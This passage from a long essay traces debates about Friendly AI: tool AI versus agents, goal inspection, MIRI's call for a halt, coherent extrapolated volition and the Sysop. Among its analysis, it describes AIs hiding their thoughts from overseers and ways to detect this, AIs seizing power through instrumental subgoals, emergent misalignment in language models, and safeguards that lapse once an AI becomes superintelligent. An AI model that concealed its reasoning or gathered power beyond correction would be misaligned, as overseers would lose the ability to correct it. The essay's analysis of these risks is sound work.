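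The institute replied that "explain the plan to the user" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into a safe program, because the program needs some measure of a good explanation. If it aims for outcomes that the user will call good, it may tell them something false to bring those outcomes about, and if it aims for a happy user, it may talk them into taking drugs. People also cannot always check the advice. A chess program's reason for a move may consist of billions of positions, and a tool might propose a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer when nobody can verify how the resulting protein would fold. Designing a safe tool would therefore require much the same specialists as designing a safe agent. The institute also denied that software naturally waits for approval. Cars adjust their own stability and trading programs place their own orders, because asking a human takes too long or adds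 too little.

Karnofsky also expected the reply that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He thought such people would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either, so he saw the remedy as security against reckless builders.

Language models began much as he had predicted, producing text for people to use as they liked. But a model that can write advice can also write commands, and developers soon connected models to software that executes them. Developers could still have kept calculation separate from action, but customers wanted the work done, as the institute's examples would suggest. Developers have also been able to withdraw or retrain models that misbehaved, so early versions did not have to be right. The premise that the first version must be right applies to a machine that nobody can withdraw, and experience with weaker machines cannot settle whether its builders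 would succeed.

### Looking inside the goal system

Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted a guarantee about what an AI is trying to do. A self-improving AI might make a million changes to its own code in succession, and none of them could be allowed to go catastrophically wrong. They thought builders might be able to give this guarantee because a computer chip behaves almost perfectly predictably, although nobody can guarantee how an AI's actions will turn out. In their example, someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue couldn't learn whether it would beat Garry Kasparov, but might learn that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

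The proposal assumed that the AI would help keep itself Friendly. If someone offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want people killed. An AI that starts out Friendly and can predict the effects of changing itself should likewise refuse any change that would make it unFriendly. The task is then to find an AI that prefers to be Friendly, rather than to add a conscience that restrains it.

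This distinction between motives and outcomes answers part of an objection by Goertzel. He had argued that a proof of safety would depend on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise. A guarantee about motives depends on much less physics, mainly on how the chip works. The distinction does not answer his other objections. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" into an exact mathematical goal, and he suspected that any general intelligence running on a realistic amount of hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. He thought GOLEM, his own design, might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

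The 2001 book was more cautious about inspection than the 2010 paper, since its table lists readable thoughts among the easier assumptions. Yudkowsky proposed a "flight recorder" in case an AI learned to hide its thoughts. If the hardware is fully deterministic and a tamper-proof device records every input with its exact timing, the builders can reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment. They then have unlimited time to look for the moment it decided to hide something. To stay undetected, the AI would have to evade both existing tools and any that people might later invent. But a complete check would take as much computing as the AI had used in its whole life. Yudkowsky doubted that the institute could afford this, and suggested a "poor man's" version in which a subsystem writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts to a permanent record.

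The low-effort version works only if the AI's wish to hide something shows up in the summaries, is recorded before the AI starts hiding anything, and is recognised by people. Researchers who look for signs of deception in the written reasoning of current language models depend on much the same conditions.

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore rejected the usual picture of an AI's goals. He criticized stories in which a superintelligence, told to make people happy, puts everyone on a dopamine drip. This machine understands people well enough to overpower them and knows that its programmers would call the plan a mistake, yet it treats its own conclusion as infallible. Loosemore argued that a machine with so little ability to doubt itself would never have become superintelligent. He preferred designs in which a great many weak constraints jointly determine each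 decision, so that no single faulty goal can control it.

The usual reply is that knowing what its programmers meant does not give the machine a motive to do it. Yudkowsky had made this point in a 2001 dialogue, in which a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy and it announces that it will turn the universe into copies of him. When he protests that he meant something else, the AI refuses to revise its goals because that would result in fewer copies. Yudkowsky's remedy, *external reference semantics*, was to have the AI treat its goals as uncertain guesses about what Friendliness is. He and Loosemore therefore agreed that a sound AI would doubt its goals, but Loosemore expected the doubt to come with intelligence, while Yudkowsky thought somebody had to build it in.

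Evidence from language models partly supports each of them. The models usually interpret instructions in the ordinary sense and weigh many considerations at once, as Loosemore hoped. But in the emergent misalignment experiments, models gave answers that people would find appalling, even though they could presumably still identify them as such.

These models have no separate place where a programmer could write a goal and trace actions back to it. Developers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language, train the network towards it and test the result. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic relies mainly on explanation and judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions, and asks Claude to put support for human oversight ahead of its other values for now. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source, so that OpenAI's rules override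 those of developers who build on its models, whose instructions generally override users'.

Yudkowsky distinguished between an AI that decides correctly, one that can learn what Friendliness is, and one that wants to learn it. He regarded getting an AI to want this as the problem unique to Friendly AI. The companies' documents help models decide correctly, and models can clearly learn from them. Developers still rely largely on a model's behaviour to judge whether it wants what the documents describe.

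Researchers have still made some progress in inspecting models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns of activity inside a misaligned model that correspond to particular kinds of character, including one they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how often the model gave misaligned answers, and training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour. These results are evidence that people can look inside a trained network and correct it, but they fall well short of a guarantee that would hold through a million changes.

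### From opposing regulation to seeking a halt

In 2001 Yudkowsky objected to regulating AI for several reasons. He thought that legislators would choose the rules that sounded most reassuring, such as unbreakable laws against harming humans, but that these were the wrong rules and a court could not check the right ones. He compared such regulation to a law requiring programmers to write well-organised code. Programmers who understood the idea would do so anyway, and the others would write code that merely looked organised. A review board would help only if one of the leading projects was less competent than the board, and it would interfere with all the others. Official approval of any theory, including his own, would also slow the search for a better one.

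Yudkowsky thought that giving up AI was impossible. The computer scientist Bill Joy had written in 2000 that "we" must relinquish certain technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity was not united enough to be a "we". He argued that even if most countries banned AI, computers would keep getting cheaper until a hostile state, a small faction or finally a lone hacker could build an AI. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban on advanced computing should first try the idea on nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

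He also argued that delay would increase the danger, because growing computing power would lower the skill needed to build an AI but not the skill needed to make it Friendly. He thought AI should come before nanotechnology because he expected a safe AI to reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He warned against preferring a policy just because it offered some hope of avoiding all risk. For example, someone might choose a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk of extinction, with a 5% chance of escaping entirely, over the certainty of facing a 20% risk, even though the first option carries a total risk of 85.5%.

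He therefore favoured "selective support", which meant speeding up the technology you want. Every supporter adds something, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its backers have enough political power. The plan depended on his estimate that making an AI Friendly would take less than a tenth of the effort of building it, so careful projects would not fall far behind careless ones. He made an exception for a vast surplus of computing power, which would let developers breed AIs by automated trial and error instead of designing them. Friendliness might then become the largest part of the work, and he wrote that humanity might survive ten leading projects but not a hundred.

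In 2010 the institute still thought that the benefits of AI and the competition to build it would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. But by then Yudkowsky and colleagues also wanted research on international cooperation and on how to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. Goertzel, who disagreed with the institute about much else, was just as sure that nobody would voluntarily halt technological progress.

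MIRI reversed its position in the 2020s. Its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time. It now wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the same case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They stressed that developers grow modern AI systems by training and do not understand the resulting systems.

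The new policy still rested largely on Yudkowsky's old fear that a superintelligence might arrive quickly and that nobody could restrain it. But he was no longer confident that programmers would understand its goals in time, and he no longer thought safety would be a small extra task. Current training is similar to the breeding he described in 2001, in that both use a lot of computing power to find what nobody knows how to design.

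A halt also avoids some of his old objections to regulation. Legislators can forbid a large training run without choosing a theory of Friendliness, and inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can judge a programmer's understanding. His point about cheap computers is still a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed international monitoring of even small clusters, and suggested a limit of about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 for anyone not monitored. Because better methods could let a builder do more with fewer chips, they also wanted to make it illegal to publish research on more efficient AI techniques.

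## What a Friendly AI was supposed to want

Programmers who could inspect and shape an AI's goals would still have to decide what those goals should be. Yudkowsky (2004) admitted in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that he avoided this question at first and "took refuge in Friendly AI structure", which meant designing an AI that could correct its goals while saying little about them. He gave one answer in 2001 and a different one in 2004, and critics were still disputing the second in 2026.

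### Doing what people ask

*Creating Friendly AI* gave a provisional answer, volition-based Friendliness. In the glossary, Yudkowsky described an AI that does what you ask if this hurts nobody else, or if you only want to change your own body, space or property. The AI also causes no involuntary pain, death or alteration, and does not intrude on anyone's personal surroundings. His one-line summary was more ambitious and called for "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity". This would require the AI to relieve pain it had not caused, for example by treating a patient in agony.

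The word "involuntary" matters most here. The AI could give you a tattoo if you asked, even though it hurts, but it could not tattoo your neighbour without their consent. The rule also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question about the doctor and the terminally ill patient, since a patient who gives informed consent does not die involuntarily.

These rules were supposed to keep the AI Friendly while it worked out something better. That had to have what Yudkowsky called *programmer independence*, meaning the AI would end up with the same values no matter who taught it. He therefore wanted the AI to learn the reasons behind people's moral judgements as well as the judgements themselves.

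Yudkowsky thought that people who keep having to answer "Why?" generally move towards common ground. Suppose someone proposes that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count for half. When asked why, she says that she would be miserable living among such people as equals, and her listeners answer that everyone counts equally. She then says that these people are responsible for 90% of all mime performances. The reason is silly, but by offering it she accepts that unequal treatment needs a justification that others could share. Because giving reasons tends to bring people closer together, two AIs that learned from two people's reasons would differ less than the two people did.

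An AI that knew the reasons behind its programmers' verdicts could also correct their mistakes. If a programmer reached a verdict from a sound principle and a false belief, the AI could keep the principle, replace the belief and reach a different verdict. Yudkowsky admitted that people often invent their reasons after reaching a verdict, but he thought this did little harm because even an invented reason has to appeal to the audience. An audience of slaveholders would accept some terrible reasons, though, and he granted that the common ground between speaker and audience is sometimes only cultural.

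### What all humans share

Yudkowsky gave his longer-term answer in a section called "The Actual Definition of Friendliness". He pictured a human mind as three layers. The bottom layer is the complex abilities and drives that evolution gave to practically everyone. The middle layer is traits that vary along a bell curve, such as the strength of an emotion. The top layer is personality, including a person's beliefs and the ideas they picked up from others. The AI would base its values on the two lower layers of humanity as a whole, and use nothing from the programmer's personality.

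To do this, it would lay everyone's dispositions on top of one another. Each possible outcome can be pictured as a point in space, and each person's preference as a cloud that is densest around the outcomes they like best. Ann wants the best for Ann and Bob wants the best for Bob, so selfish preferences produce billions of clouds in different places, and their total is thin everywhere. People who want everyone to do well have clouds in roughly the same place, and these add up. Yudkowsky compared the selfish preferences to ordinary light and the shared ones to a laser.

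Yudkowsky tested the idea with an example of two children sharing a candy bar. The boy says he should get all of it, and the girl says they should split it evenly. If an adult splits the difference between these demands, the boy gets three-quarters, which Yudkowsky considered plainly unfair. He thought that some judgements of fairness are basic and that a majority should settle them. If 95% of humanity favours splitting the Solar System evenly, he argued, it makes no difference that the other 5% each think it fairer to own all of it, since each names a different owner.

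The example is easy because the children have equal claims. If the girl had bought the candy bar, or the boy had missed lunch, sensible adults would disagree about how to divide it, and their overlaid views might form two dense clusters. Biases also cancel out only when they point in different directions. Nearly all humans care more about humans than about pigs, so overlaying their views would reinforce this bias just as it would reinforce altruism.

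Yudkowsky did not require perfect agreement. He thought a solution would converge sufficiently if it met three conditions:

- *Definitional feasibility.* It converges at least as far as human intuitions do. He guessed that at least 95% of people would call it unFriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis. It takes that much agreement to distinguish a Friendly AI from, say, an AI that values cats.
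- *Navigational feasibility.* It is at least as good as any solution a living human would develop, even one whose mind had moved into a computer and improved itself to superintelligence. If this is not obvious, any extra risk must be small compared with the risk of a planetary disaster from nanotechnology, biological weapons or unFriendly AI.
- *Normative political feasibility.* Whatever remains unsettled matters very little to any individual compared with the gain that everyone shares, or is too unpredictable for anyone to exploit.

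The political condition would leave people with little reason to fight over the details.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

By May 2004 Yudkowsky had a new proposal. He opened it with a "misleading terminology alert", explaining that he still used the words "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence" although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. That phrase is clumsy, but it makes it harder to imagine the AI as a person with opinions. He also warned that the subject was dangerously enjoyable to argue about. Members of the SL4 mailing list had to donate to the institute before speculating about what humanity would turn out to want, at $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity.

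The proposal starts from requests that rest on mistakes. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and used *volition* for the sense in which he wants box B, since he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. An AI that simply did what people asked might give Fred the empty box and leave him disappointed.

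Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would want if they changed in certain ways. Yudkowsky expected the AI to do this using a model of each person's mind, and he described four such changes.

| If people... | What changes | Yudkowsky's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | They lose false beliefs | Fred asks for box B |
| thought faster | They have more time and brainpower for the same problem | Someone after a banana replaces an elaborate system of ropes and sticks with three ropes and a teddy bear |
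| were more the people they wished they were | They lose drives that they disown | Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing; with less hatred, he is horrified at the idea |
| had grown up farther together | They influence one another | Nobody makes decisions alone in a padded cell |

Some of these changes take Fred a long way from his present self, a gap Yudkowsky called *distance*. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree with the answer once someone explained it. At a medium distance he would need a long education first, and at a long distance he would find the answer incomprehensible. The AI would also measure *spread*, its uncertainty about what Fred would want, and *muddle*, the degree to which he contradicts himself. A muddled person might not want a banana if he got one tomorrow, but complain if he didn't get one.

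Yudkowsky did not recommend that people treat their friends this way. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human helper should go no further, because people are bad at extrapolating and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good".

*Coherence* means strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, provided that these are clear and predictable and that few people strongly disagree. So a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. The AI should not fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

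Where people's wishes diverged because humanity had not yet made some decision, the AI would keep the options open and wait. If their wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, it would call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

Two days after he wrote this, Yudkowsky decided that he had mistakenly described a good world to live in when he needed to describe an *initial dynamic*, a starting procedure that finds out which procedure people would like to replace it with. He concluded that the rules about coherence mostly belonged to the good world. A starting procedure that requires compromise is very hard to replace, because people would have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement. He left both versions in the essay and added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005.

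### Technical and philosophical failure

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky distinguished two ways well-meaning builders can fail. In a *technical failure*, the AI does not work the way its builders think it does. In a *philosophical failure*, they are trying to build the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone.

He illustrated technical failure with a possibly apocryphal story about an army that trained a neural network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network passed its tests but was useless afterwards. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

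His example of a philosophical failure was an AI with the goal of bringing about communism. The first communists valued people's happiness and sincerely predicted that their system would increase it, but the prediction turned out to be false. An AI with that value could abandon the prediction when the evidence went against it, but an AI with communism as its goal would carry on, because its programmer had in effect asked for box A.

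Yudkowsky had already discussed both problems in 2004. A machine trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He later argued about this case with the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. In the science-fiction story *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people from pain but take away their liberty. Yudkowsky thought any short list of moral principles would lead to this sort of result, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives and a machine that served ten of them perfectly would ignore the rest.

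Extrapolation is meant to prevent philosophical failure, because the AI looks for mistakes that its builders would regret. It does nothing to prevent technical failure and may well make it more likely, since extrapolating humanity's wishes is far harder to program than ten principles. Philosophical failure also remains possible, because builders could define "extrapolate" badly and get exactly what they specified.

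### Whether people would agree

Twenty years after the essay, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) perhaps the most popular account of what an AI should optimise, although it dated the idea to 2001. The most obvious objection is that people might know all the facts, think as clearly as possible and still want different things. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that our complex, culturally learned ethics rests on a core that all humans share. *Positive Alignment* (2026) is more sympathetic to CEV, which it treats as a forerunner of its own approach, but it does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It plans instead for many actors with different goals.

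Yudkowsky said that the AI must not force agreement, and that humanity might not want anything coherent. But he expected much disagreement to disappear, because much of it comes from factual mistakes, poor reasoning and impulses that people would rather not have. He also reused the laser analogy from 2001. In it, Israelis and Palestinians may hate each other, as may Indians and Pakistanis, and these hatreds cancel out, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up.

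Other defenders reply that people need not agree about everything. *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2017) points out that people's preferences often differ without conflicting. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia that Yudkowsky helped to write, suggests that nearly everyone might agree on not being turned into paperclips, but not on the best pizza toppings. This makes the proposal easier to defend but less useful, because such limited agreement would rule out some disasters without settling how an AI should divide up a galaxy.

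*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) provides some mathematical support for Yudkowsky's optimism. It proves that, under broad conditions, a rational agent can expect to benefit from refining its values if doing so takes little enough time and effort. Refinement can also turn a zero-sum conflict into one where both sides can gain, and it improves the outcome each side can expect from bargaining. The proofs assume that reflection takes almost no time or effort, which is unrealistic for people but perhaps less so for an AI that reflects on their behalf. Two sides that strike a better bargain may still want different things, so the results are stronger evidence that reflection reduces conflict than that it leads to agreement.

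### Who sets it up, and who is counted

The outcome may also depend on choices the programmers make at the start, such as how far to extrapolate and in what order to apply the changes. Yudkowsky accepted that different starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard. He did not mind, as long as they all produced a good place to live, and remarked that a bird chirping at the programmers' window could also change the course of history. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a programmer might be able to predict what a particular setting would do and use it to get the future they want, which nobody can do with a bird.

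Yudkowsky suggested that a *Last Judge* might look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. After a no, the builders could try something else, such as extrapolating an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people. He would allow them about three attempts, since builders who went through sixteen versions to find one they liked would be choosing the future themselves. The judge might reject an outcome just because it was unfamiliar. As an example, Yudkowsky imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended, but most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage.

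*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) asks the more basic question of why extrapolated wishes should have any special authority. CEV assumes that an idealised state nobody has ever been in reflects human values more truly than the messy preferences people express. That assumption seems right for Fred and his diamond, but it is much harder to defend if the AI has to imagine Fred with a new character and another fifty years of growing up. Expressed preferences have problems too. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* warns that a motivated person or AI can manipulate an insecure alignment target with money, rhetoric or hacking.

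The main argument for extrapolation has always been that the alternatives are worse. Nick Tarleton (2010), in a paper also called *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that programming any specific moral theory into an AI would raise many philosophical problems and immediate ethical ones. He preferred a system that discovers which goals we would want it to have on reflection, though he acknowledged that parts of the proposal were underspecified. Muehlhauser and Louie Helm reviewed evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human values are complex and hard to specify, and also recommended theories based on what people would ideally prefer. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* gives the example of builders who want an AI to follow "liberal democratic values". If they might later want to adjust their definition slightly, they would not want to be stuck with the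 original a million years from now.

Yudkowsky defended counting all of humanity with a thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew with the same job. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be useless, so the best they can do is tell him to distrust his current opinions, extrapolate what he would want if he were wiser, and include the whole world. They should then take their own advice. The two sides agree only on this procedure, which the al-Qaeda programmers accept because they expect it to lead everyone to Islam, but *A theory of appropriateness* interprets the story as one in which the two sides discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky said he didn't know whether such projects would still have something to fight over.

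"The whole world" is also imprecise. Yudkowsky would start with the humans alive at the time and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, so chimpanzees would have no say in that decision. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* refers readers to Wei Dai's post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, a story in which a villain makes a trillion slightly different digital copies of himself just before the AI is due to start, leaving everyone else with less than 1% of the influence. Builders could refuse to count copies, but that would be another rule they had to choose.

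Yudkowsky considered giving every individual their own extrapolated wish instead. He rejected this as a starting point because it could never be undone, while a collective procedure could later hand power to individuals. He also worried that an AI extrapolating only a six-month-old's own wishes might turn the child into a kind of super-infant, since nothing in the child's mind specifies that it should become an adult.

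But a collective procedure might be cruel. Yudkowsky imagined a case in which only 20% of people are nice. The other 80% might let anyone with enough computing power create and torture innocent conscious beings, since the majority would lose nothing by it. He called this a real possibility but refused to build in a bill of rights, which he thought would amount to taking over the world. He also expected that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

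*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) takes the opposite view. It criticises CEV for being "volitional all the way down", so that if idealised humanity approved of some benevolent deception, the AI would deceive people. It proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules that the AI could not violate, whatever anyone wanted. Almost any set of goals needs these to succeed, and people could pursue different values above the floor. Yudkowsky would object that somebody still has to choose the floor, but a few general requirements leave less room for error than a complete moral code. Without such requirements, the Last Judge may be the only protection against a cruel majority.

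### Whether anyone could compute it

Yudkowsky called writing an ordinary program to extrapolate volition "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless", and wanted to teach a generally intelligent AI to do it instead. But that AI would have to be very capable and already safe before it had worked out what it was supposed to want. Arbital therefore doesn't recommend CEV for a first AI, and recommends it later only to builders who trust their ability to give a superintelligence a very complicated goal.

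Even a superintelligence could not predict people perfectly, because chance events at the quantum level affect what they do. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might also be a person, which raises an ethical problem. Yudkowsky's answer to the first problem was that a population may be easier to predict than an individual. The AI might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of extrapolated humanity would accept some proposal, without knowing how any particular person would vote. He thought this might be enough for "emergency first aid", after which people could make their own decisions. He conceded that avoiding conscious simulations might bias the results, and wrote, "Ask me again about this problem in a year." He also conceded that too much uncertainty would make CEV unworkable.

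Builders would also find it hard to tell whether the AI had extrapolated correctly. They could check its factual claims against the world, which is one reason *Position* favours starting with accuracy, but they would have no idealised humanity to check its extrapolation against.

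## The benevolent superintelligence in charge

An AI that acts for all of humanity, and whose conclusions nobody can check, sounds a lot like a ruler. The name "Friendly AI" encouraged this impression. "Friendly" usually describes how a person treats you, so the name suggested a kind ruler when paired with the institute's most vivid example, a machine that controlled all the matter in the Solar System.

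### The Transition Guide and the Sysop

Yudkowsky called the first Friendly superintelligence a *Transition Guide*. It would develop nanotechnology safely, work out what came next, and guide humanity to whatever life is like after the Singularity. He thought it could develop nanotechnology quickly. A mind that could predict how proteins fold could design molecular machinery, order the DNA from one commercial laboratory, and have another laboratory use it to make the proteins. This has turned out to be harder than he suggested. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins in 2020, but nanotechnology of this kind has not followed.

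The Transition Guide might then build a *Sysop*, old computing slang for the system operator who runs a bulletin board, or turn itself into one. The Sysop would make it impossible to kill, injure or alter anyone without their permission, much as an operating system stops one program from writing to another's memory. Yudkowsky placed it between "your friendly local wish-granting genie, and a law of physics".

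Someone who disliked the arrangement might hardly notice it. They could do whatever they liked with the matter they owned, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone else's house, they would get something like an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy. He wanted to show that an all-powerful machine need not be meddlesome.

He also sketched how it might begin. The Sysop would sweep the Earth with microscopic machines and offer everyone a choice between moving their minds into computers, with a six-billionth share of the Solar System, and staying on the old Earth, either for good or while they thought it over. Since a mind in a computer could copy itself so many times within seconds that each copy had too little computing power, anyone creating a new citizen might have to give it a minimum amount.

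Yudkowsky took much of his imagery from *Diaspora*, a 1997 novel by Greg Egan in which most people live as software in independent communities called polises. He thought Egan had skipped over a problem. If attack is easier than defence, one aggressive superintelligence could eventually conquer every polis without strong enough protection. If defence is easier, a cruel polis could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could break in to help them. A single operating system underneath all the polises would prevent both.

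He compared the first danger to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each of 100 independent AIs has a 1% chance of becoming an aggressor, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. But this matters only if one aggressor can defeat the other 99 together. A single Sysop avoids repeated draws, but everything then depends on that one AI. If it turns out to be cruel, there is no other polis to escape to.

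### Having power and using it

Some people objected that a truly Friendly AI would not take so much power, even temporarily. Yudkowsky replied that they were confusing absolute physical power with absolute social power, the kind a dictator exercises over people. He agreed that a Friendly AI would not be a dictator, but argued that an entity could have unlimited physical power and never use it, in which case we would not notice that it existed.

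He thought humans had learned to fear power from other humans. He imagined four equally competent people competing to lead a tribe twenty thousand years ago:

- The first openly wants the job for its perks.
- The second wants to help the tribe and expects to do as well as anyone else.
- The third wants to help and sincerely, but wrongly, believes he would do far better than the others.
- The fourth wants the perks, and lies about her motives and abilities.

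Nobody has a reason to support the first, the second has nothing special to promise, and people are good at spotting liars, so the third wins. Over many generations, evolution favours people who seek power while honestly but mistakenly believing that everyone will benefit.

Humans also prefer power that they can use for any purpose. Rockefeller could have spent his charitable donations on something else, whereas many of Gandhi's followers would have left him if he had turned violent. Yudkowsky argued that an AI built around its goals would have neither bias. It would therefore need no rule against gathering power, and the Transition Guide should race to superintelligence and acquire as much material power as possible. He said this conclusion held only if humans alone are corruptible by power.

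Having power is different from using it, but the Sysop would use its power all the time. It would enforce one law everywhere, divide up the Solar System and decide what counts as a person. Yudkowsky noticed part of this problem. He quoted a passage from *Diaspora* in which "intervention without consent became impossible" once a new mind became self-aware, and he inserted "defined how?" after both "self-aware" and "consent". Whoever defines those terms is making law, which is social power even if nobody gives orders.

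Power can also matter when nobody uses it. Yudkowsky measured freedom by the percentage of a person's actions that nobody interferes with. But in *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the slave depends on the master's goodwill. People living under a Sysop would depend on its goodwill in much the same way. Comparing the Sysop to a law of physics doesn't remove this worry, because a Sysop, unlike gravity, makes decisions.

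The claim about evolved minds has a different weakness. In the same book, Yudkowsky listed subgoals that would help an AI achieve almost any goal, such as becoming more effective and turning all available matter, including human bodies, into computers. An AI could therefore seize control even if it had no love of power. He answered that such subgoals have no "magical powers" and that a Friendly AI would reject any that conflicted with Friendliness. This is a reasonable answer, but it means the argument shows absolute power to be safe only with an AI that is already reliably Friendly.

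People also limit power to guard against honest mistakes, since a selfless ruler who misunderstands what people want can do as much damage as a greedy one. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI never to hide anything from its programmers, because they would know more about Friendliness than it did. But he expected nearly all such safeguards to lapse once the AI became superintelligent, and he could easily think of cases where he would want it to hide its actions from him. By then, nobody could correct the AI if it was wrong.

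### Whether the connotation was fair

It is unfair to read the definition of Friendly AI as describing a kind ruler, since a Friendly AI could run a city's traffic lights and nothing else. Yudkowsky called the discussion of the Sysop technically "a side issue" and gave it about ten pages out of some 280. He used it as a stress test, because the more power an AI has, the more its Friendliness matters. He also said that programmers should not decide whether to have a Sysop. The AI would choose one only if it expected good results, and he listed several things that would count against it, such as discovering that no single entity can be trusted with power. Even the misery of people who simply hate Sysops might outweigh the suffering a Sysop would prevent.

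But he thought a Sysop was the likely outcome, and he wrote that the ultimate purpose of AI beyond the human level was to create a Transition Guide. Elsewhere in the book he promised that AIs could become people's friends and drinking companions after "the Guardians or the Transition Guide". Readers who associated Friendly AI with a guardian of the human race were right about what he expected, even if they had misread his definition.

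He imagined the Sysop as something closer to a self-enforcing constitution than to a king with a personality, so "ruler" is still slightly the wrong word. In a footnote, he called it a guardian of destiny and "not a participant in it", and suggested that making it a citizen might be an unnecessary risk. The word "Friendly" did little to convey this less familiar idea.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

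In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom offered more precise terms. An *oracle* only answers questions. A *genie* carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A *sovereign* acts in the world on its own judgement to pursue aims that may be broad and long-range.

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book, compared these types in her guide *Superintelligence 15* by how far an AI pursues goals and how much say people continue to have in what it does. She pointed out that an AI with an ordinary office job would count as a sovereign, even though the word suggests a monarch, and that her readers would too if they were artificial.

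The types also apply to weak systems. Bostrom counted a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle. Quillette (2024) classed ChatGPT as an oracle. It classed the Custom GPTs that OpenAI released in November 2023 as genies, because users could connect them to actions. These labels fairly describe how people used the two products, though neither was a superintelligence.

The Sysop was a sovereign that would treat individuals much as a genie does. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), also calls for a sovereign, at least at first. Goertzel proposed a third, the "Nanny AI", in *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity Until It's Better Understood?* (2012). It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, watch the world through a powerful surveillance network and command a large force of robots. It would stop anyone from developing technology that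 threatened humanity, and work to end disease, involuntary death and scarcity.

| Proposal | Type | Who has a continuing say | When its authority ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysop | Sovereign | Individuals, over their own bodies and property | No date given |
| CEV | Sovereign, at least at first | Humanity as the AI extrapolates it | When extrapolated humanity prefers something else |
| Nanny AI | Sovereign with limited intelligence | A strong majority of people, who could block its actions | Within 200 years, when it hands over to a more intelligent AI |

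Goertzel's Nanny proposal most resembles a government, although he had rejected the institute's "Scary Idea" only two years earlier. He wanted the Nanny to give researchers more time. Its builders would give it strong inhibitions against rapidly increasing its own intelligence or removing those inhibitions. People might understand such a machine better than a Sysop, but its inhibitions would have to last for up to two centuries while it controlled the police.

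Bostrom doubted that oracles are simply safer than genies, and genies safer than sovereigns. Any of the three could do roughly what the others do, and genies differ little from sovereigns. An oracle or genie also gives great power to whoever commands it. Yudkowsky had another objection to oracles, which *Superintelligence 15* reprints. A superintelligent oracle would have to choose what to learn, which of countless possible answers to give and how to improve its own code, so its builders would still have to get its goals right. People imagine that a machine which only answers questions needs no goals, because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing one.

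Grace doubted that supervision would always help. A genie that described its plan and asked for approval first would have to pick out the details that might bother you, because the future is too large to describe in full. If it is wrong about your values and doesn't know how, it won't know which details to mention. Supervision also takes time. A daily check might slow an AI very little, but an AI that needed approval for each decision about its own resources could lose out to AIs that didn't.

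### Two strawberries

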